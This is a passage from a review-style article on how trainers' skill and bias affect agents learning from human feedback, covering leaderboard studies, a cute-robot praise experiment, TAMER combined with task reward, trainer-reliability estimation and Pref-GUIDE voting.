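People in the two social groups trained for longer and gave feedback on more placements than people in the other groups. Their agents also cleared more lines on average, but the paper reports only curves of group averages, without a significance test or a measure of how much scores varied between agents. So the study can't show whether the leaderboard helped weak trainers catch up or mainly helped good ones.

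The active social group had a longer average training time than the passive one but a shorter median. Notifications may have led a few people to train for a very long time without increasing the typical trainer's time, although the difference could also be due to chance.

The researchers used mouse movements over the leaderboard's tabs as a rough measure of interest in it. More than half of the people in the social groups moved the mouse there at least once. Those who did this more often tended to have better agents, with correlations of 0.72 in the passive group and 0.67 in the active group. These correlations don't show that looking at the leaderboard improved anyone's teaching, because people whose agents rank highly have more reason to look and people who train for longer have more opportunities.

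The papers also disagree about whether the notifications improved the agents' learning. The first 2014 paper found no further improvement. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014) also found none, and suggests that some trainers were teaching more complex behaviour that suited a different measure of success. But *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), also a study of 85 people, concludes that notifications did improve learning.

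The difference may come from how the researchers scored the agents. According to the 2018 article, the leaderboard showed a score as well as the agent's performance, and agents from both social groups did better under a scoring rule that trainers might have been trying to optimise. Many versions of Tetris, for example, give extra points for clearing several lines at once. An agent that builds up the pile for those points takes more risks and may clear fewer lines overall. If trainers were chasing points, the leaderboard worked as intended but directed their effort at a different goal from the one the researchers measured.

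The leaderboard in the museum study had at most a slight effect, but visitors there couldn't respond to competition by training for days. Displays may help mainly by getting people to train longer. If so, they would do little when everyone has the same short session.

### What people can tell by watching

A performance graph gives trainers new information only if they can't already see how well the agent is learning. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, tested how well people can judge this from behaviour alone. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room without breaking the furniture and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. Each robot appeared in three videos, from early, middle and late in its learning. After each video, people estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned.

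On average, viewers' estimates closely followed the robots' actual progress. Viewers rated the cleaning robot as ahead early on and the other robot as ahead later, which matched the real scores. That match is stronger evidence than the rise in their estimates, since they saw the videos in order and probably expected improvement. Because people seemed able to judge progress from the videos, a performance graph may work more by motivating trainers than by informing them.

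People were less reliable about how the robots learned. One thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, although its algorithm only stored a value for each action in each position. In an earlier set of nine interviews, a viewer believed that a similar agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. A trainer with such beliefs might assume the agent had understood and stop correcting it too early.

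The study can't show whether this happens, because the robots had finished learning before anyone watched and no viewer gave them feedback. Hilpert and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as teachers and measured only their impressions.

### Does a cute robot get too much praise?

A robot's appearance might also influence its trainer. People tend to give more praise than punishment, and Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a cute face strengthens this tendency. They displayed one of two faces on a tablet attached to a robot. The cute face had baby-like proportions, with large eyes in the middle of the screen, and the control face had small eyes near the top.

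Fourteen people judged recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Everyone saw two successful attempts and two failures with each face, and could press "p" for praise or "n" for criticism throughout. They rated the cute face as cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for the other (p < 0.01).

People gave the robot an average of 2.65 positive presses for every negative one when it had the cute face, compared with 1.71 when it had the control face. The difference was not significant (p = 0.061, one-sided), although the paper's conclusion describes it as a statistical effect. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12. The robot's gripper also broke partway through the study, which lowered people's opinion of the robot, though the researchers say the pattern of feedback remained similar.

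Even a reliable increase in praise wouldn't necessarily be harmful, because the extra praise could be accurate if it went to successful attempts. Extra praise for failures would mislead an agent. Eggers and colleagues published the ratios overall but not separately for successes and failures, so the results don't show whether the cute face made people's feedback less accurate.

The robot also didn't learn from these people. They judged recordings and knew that their feedback would be used later, if at all. In a separate test, the researchers trained TAMER agents in a small grid world with preset levels of positive feedback. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, the agent never scored above −18 in ten attempts. This shows that too much praise can harm a TAMER agent, but the test didn't use the participants' feedback or involve either face.

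## Can a learning algorithm make the trainer's skill matter less?

A TAMER agent learns only from its trainer, so it can't detect the trainer's mistakes. Researchers have tried to make agents less dependent on one person by letting them also learn from the task's score, by estimating how reliable each trainer is, and by pooling feedback from many people.

A new learning algorithm can help every trainer without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose people's agents score between 10 and 50, and the algorithm raises every score by 30 points. The best and worst trainers are still 40 points apart.

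### Adding the task's own score

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Mountain Car agent two sources of information: the task's score and a reward model that a person had already trained. The agent learned from the score with Sarsa for 500 episodes. The researchers tested eight ways of using the reward model to help it, and the most effective was to choose the action with the highest value of

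Q(s, a) + β × H(s, a)

Here Q is the agent's estimate of the future score from taking action *a* in situation *s*, H is the predicted human reward, and β is a weight that shrinks by 2 percent after every episode.

Suppose a trainer wrongly prefers accelerating left in some situation, so H is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The agent has learned from the score that left is worth −100 and right −98. When β is 10, adding β × H to these values gives −95 for left and −103 for right, so the agent follows the trainer. After 80 episodes β has fallen below 2 and the agent accelerates right, so a mistaken trainer can slow this agent down but can't mislead it permanently.

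Knox and Stone had reward models from 19 trainers but used only two, the best and one from near the middle of the group. The best trainer's model performed better when used alone, but most of the eight methods worked about equally well with either model. This is some evidence that the task's score can narrow the gap between a typical trainer and an excellent one. One method did the opposite by giving the agent an extra option, "do what the trained model would do", which helped with the best trainer's model but did much worse with the middling one.

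Nobody tested a weak trainer's model, so the experiment can't show whether the score would have rescued the people whose agents fail.

The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), has the same gap. It reused the two Mountain Car trainers and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, for which one of the researchers trained the model. Using human reward to guide the agent's choice of actions worked better than adding it to the task's score. Only the second method distorts the agent's estimates of what each action is worth.

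Knox and Stone also built a version in which a person can train the agent while it learns from the score. The person's influence grows in situations they have recently trained and fades elsewhere, regardless of how well they train, so a weak trainer who keeps going would keep their influence. The only trainer was one of the researchers, and each condition had three runs.

Learning from the score might also help weak trainers because the agent improves even when their feedback is poor, which soon gives them better behaviour to judge. That could weaken the loop in which a bad agent is hard to teach and therefore stays bad, but neither study tested this.

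### How much weight should the person get?

GUIDE, the method from the 50-person studies, adds the trainer's rating to the task's reward at every step. In the treasure hunt, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for finding the treasure, and ratings run from −1 to 1. If the software doesn't rescale these numbers, even constant full approval only cancels the point lost at each step, so the agent can't gain points by walking in circles. A trainer could still mislead the agent by fully approving of wandering and fully disapproving of every step towards the treasure. The agent would then lose 2 points for each step towards the treasure, and from more than five steps away it would do better to wander (ignoring the discount factor).

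GUIDE also doesn't reduce the trainer's influence over time. When the live session ends, a model that imitates the trainer's ratings, including the mistaken ones, replaces the trainer.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, measured how the weight given to a noisy human signal affects learning. They used recordings of brain activity from 12 people who had watched a robot, because the brain responds in a characteristic way when a person sees a mistake. Software estimated the probability *p* that the person had seen an error, and a simulated robot arm learned from

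task reward + α(0.5 − *p*)

| Weight α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

The results varied a lot within each condition, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With α at 0.3, the arm learned faster than with task reward alone for nearly all 12 people, including those whose signals the software read less accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) reports a similar benefit for people with weaker signals. But the quality of someone's brain signal isn't the same as their skill as a trainer. Kim and colleagues also took the recordings from an existing dataset, so nobody was reacting to the arm they helped to train.

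### How many trainers reached each score

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with their continuous version of Deep TAMER by plotting the percentage of the 50 trainers whose agents reached each score. If trainers made no difference, the curve would stay at 100 percent up to the score everyone reached and then drop straight to zero. A gentle slope means the trainers' results are spread out.

In bowling the two curves were close together. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, more trainers reached the plotted scores with GUIDE, and the average success rate of all 50 trainers' agents was up to 40 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues call this robustness to individual differences. A randomly chosen person is more likely to train a good agent with GUIDE, but scores can rise without the gaps between trainers shrinking. They give no figure for the spread between trainers, and write that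 they have not explored how to reduce the differences.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the task's score, because the two methods also differ in how people give feedback and how far ahead the agents look. The curves leave out agents that learned from the score alone, so they don't show how many trainers did better than no trainer.

### Estimating whom to trust

If the right weight depends on the trainer, an algorithm could try to learn it. Cederborg and colleagues set their Pac-Man software to treat every trainer as right 70 percent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez instead estimated this rate, C, separately for each trainer.

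When there are two possible actions and no other evidence, each "right" from a trainer multiplies the odds that the action is the better one by C/(1 − C), where C is the trainer's reliability, and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. Suppose three trainers with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 all say "right". The odds are 9 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77 percent. An algorithm that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for everyone would calculate 98 percent. If the trainer with a reliability of 0.2 said "wrong" instead, the correct probability would rise to 98 percent, because that trainer is usually mistaken.

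The algorithm has to estimate C without knowing which actions are right, so it uses what the agent has learned from the game's score. If P is the current probability that an action is the best one, the new estimate is

C = (P × number of "rights" + (1 − P) × number of "wrongs") / total number of responses

If a trainer has said "right" eight times and "wrong" twice about an action, the algorithm estimates C at 0.74 when the action is 90 percent likely to be best, and at 0.26 when it is only 10 percent likely. The algorithm then recalculates P with the new C, repeats the process, and averages the estimates over the situations the agent meets.

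In a small Pac-Man game, the agent's estimates of eight trainers' reliabilities, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all approached the true values. The agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer had a reliability of 0.8 and faster than one with no trainers. A trainer who was right 20 percent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 percent of the time.

A program that already knew how to play simulated all eight trainers, giving wrong responses at a fixed rate. Real trainers' mistakes follow patterns. Someone may judge most Tetris placements well but misunderstand holes, or raise their standards as the agent improves. A single reliability estimate per trainer can't represent either pattern, and Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for different groups of situations. Random responses contain no information, so even a perfect estimate can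 only stop them from doing harm. An agent with no other trainer then has to learn from the score alone.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) improves the method by inferring the best actions from all trainers together, so that each trainer's feedback can be checked against the others'. The agent also requests feedback on the actions it is least sure about. In Pac-Man, feedback on these actions raised the area under the learning curve, a measure of how fast the agent learned, from 547 without feedback to 661, but feedback on randomly chosen actions already raised it to 632. The researchers again simulated the four trainers and left tests with people to future work.

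*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares trainers only with one another, without using the task's score. Simulated experts chose the better of two examples of behaviour. From these choices, the algorithm learns one shared reward model and a trust value for each expert. It ignores experts whose trust is near zero and reverses the choices of those whose trust is negative.

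Reversing the reward model and every trust value at the same time predicts exactly the same choices, so the data alone can't determine which version is right. The algorithm resolves this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores every example the same, so the majority determines which version it learns. With three reliable experts and one who tended to prefer the worse example, it found the right version in all 200 runs. When the reward model started with large random values instead, it did so in only 36 percent of runs, even with equal initial trust. With one reliable expert and three who tended to prefer the worse example, the algorithm never found the right version when it started with equal scores.

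Real trainers rarely reverse all their feedback, but many can make the same mistake. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, about as many people rewarded a dog for walking backwards along the path as rewarded only correct steps. A method that relies on majority feedback can't correct a mistake that most trainers make.

### From ratings to comparisons

Pref-GUIDE is the main attempt to reduce differences between trainers using data from real people. Ji and Chen tested it on feedback from the 50 GUIDE trainers. The method is based on the observation that a single person's ratings are inconsistent. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to map short clips of the agent's behaviour, with similar-looking clips close together. Most people gave neighbouring clips very different ratings, though this pattern was less clear in bowling than in the two maze games.

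Ji and Chen attribute this to standards that shift during training, which fits MacGlashan and colleagues' findings. The map alone can't establish that, because random slips and varying reaction times would also give similar clips different ratings. Two clips that the network treats as similar may also differ in a way that matters to a person, such as whether the agent has already searched that corridor.

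A learning algorithm can allow for a trainer's shifting standards by comparing each rating only with others given at about the same time. Suppose a trainer rates a detour 0.6 and the best route 0.9 early in training, but later rates them −0.2 and 0.3. The best route is rated higher both times, but a model fitted to the raw numbers learns from data in which the early detour is rated higher than the late best route.

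Pref-GUIDE Individual builds a reward model for each person in three steps:

1. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares the ratings of all 45 possible pairs. It then moves along by one clip and repeats this.
2. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the range, it records a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is a difference of less than 0.1.
3. It trains the reward model to predict the comparisons. The predicted probability that clip A beats clip B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the clip's score.

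Ten minutes of ratings, at two per second, give about 10,800 different pairs. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either the five-second limit or the ties. The drop without the limit supports the idea that ratings are more consistent over short periods. However, the comparisons don't correct for slow reactions. If someone responds a second later than the software assumes, each rating is still assigned to a clip two places too late.

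*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses a similar idea for recorded clips. Its method, R4, learns from the order of a person's ratings and ignores the distances between them, so it doesn't matter that one person used four rating levels and another used 12. The paper reports that, with ratings from eight people, R4 learned faster and scored higher than an earlier rating method on both tasks (p < 0.006). But R4 compares clips from the whole session, so it could still learn the wrong order from someone whose standards shift.

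### How the vote works

Pref-GUIDE Voting takes the same pairs of clips and asks all 50 people's reward models which clip is better. A model gives clip A one point if it clearly prefers A, half a point for a tie, and nothing if it prefers B. Here is a vote with five models, where a difference of less than 0.1 counts as a tie:

| Model | Score for clip A | Score for clip B | Points for A |
|---|---|---|---|
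| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

Clip A gets 3.5 of 5 points, or 0.7. The software then trains a final reward model on these results. To predict a probability of 0.7, the model has to score A about 0.85 higher than B. A majority vote would record a win for A and lose the information that the models disagreed. Ji and Chen also tried majority voting, and it did worse.

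Careless trainers do limited damage in such a vote. Suppose 35 models pick the better clip 80 percent of the time and the other 15 guess. The better clip then gets 0.71 on average instead of 0.80, so the vote still favors it, but less strongly. Mistakes that most people share don't cancel out the way random guesses do.

### What voting achieved

After the live session, Ji and Chen continued training each person's agent for 15 more minutes in bowling and 50 in the maze games. Among the 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing ratings over short periods therefore seems to help only when the ratings are already reasonably good.

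Voting gave the best results in every game, both for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. In the maze games it also beat a reward hand-designed by experts. On curves like those for GUIDE and Deep TAMER, the largest share of trainers reached the plotted scores with voting, in each game and at each time.

This is partly because voting used far more feedback, 500 minutes in each maze game instead of one person's ten. But quantity doesn't explain all of it, because a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons without a vote did worse in the maze games.

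With voting, agents from the top 15 trainers performed about as well as agents from all 50, which Ji and Chen take as evidence that the method depends less on individual trainers. That is probably right, but if all 50 models voted in both cases, similar results would be hard to avoid because the agents learned from nearly the same judgements. A trainer could then affect the result only through the agent they handed over and the clips it supplied. The paper describes a vote of 50 but also mentions a reward model trained on just the top 15, so it isn't clear which comparison Ji and Chen made.

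They also counted how often each group's models voted with the winning side. Models trained by the 15 people with the lowest test scores cast 29 to 30 percent of the winning votes, almost equal to their share of the group, and those trained by the top 15 cast 30 to 31 percent. Every model has one vote, so these figures mainly show that low scorers' models agreed with the winning side about as often as high scorers' models did. Perhaps the low scorers' judgements were nearly as good when compared over a few seconds. But the shares would also be nearly equal if most of the models were close to guessing.

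### What a consensus can't do

Voting begins only after the live session, so a weak trainer still spends those ten minutes with a weak agent and gives it no better feedback than before. The method also needs many people to have trained agents on the same task, which is realistic for a company that sells thousands of identical robots but not for one person teaching a robot something new.

Combining feedback from several people takes away each trainer's control over what the agent learns. In a treasure hunt, everyone wants the same thing, so disagreement is mostly error. At home, one person may want a robot to keep its distance and another may want it to come close, and an average of the two would suit neither. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes a compromise: grouping people with similar preferences and learning a reward for each group. Its tests of unreliable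 feedback used scripted errors, so they don't show whether the method can tell a person with unusual wishes from a poor trainer.

Inconsistency is also a problem when people correct a robot instead of rewarding it. *GAINS* (2026) deals with people who step in at different moments in similar situations, because they react late or judge differently. Its agent explores cautiously and learns the whole range of results an action might lead to, not just the average. It can then distinguish an action that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a correction from one that reliably gives a middling result. The method works without a crowd, but it needs a signal showing whether the task succeeded or failed.
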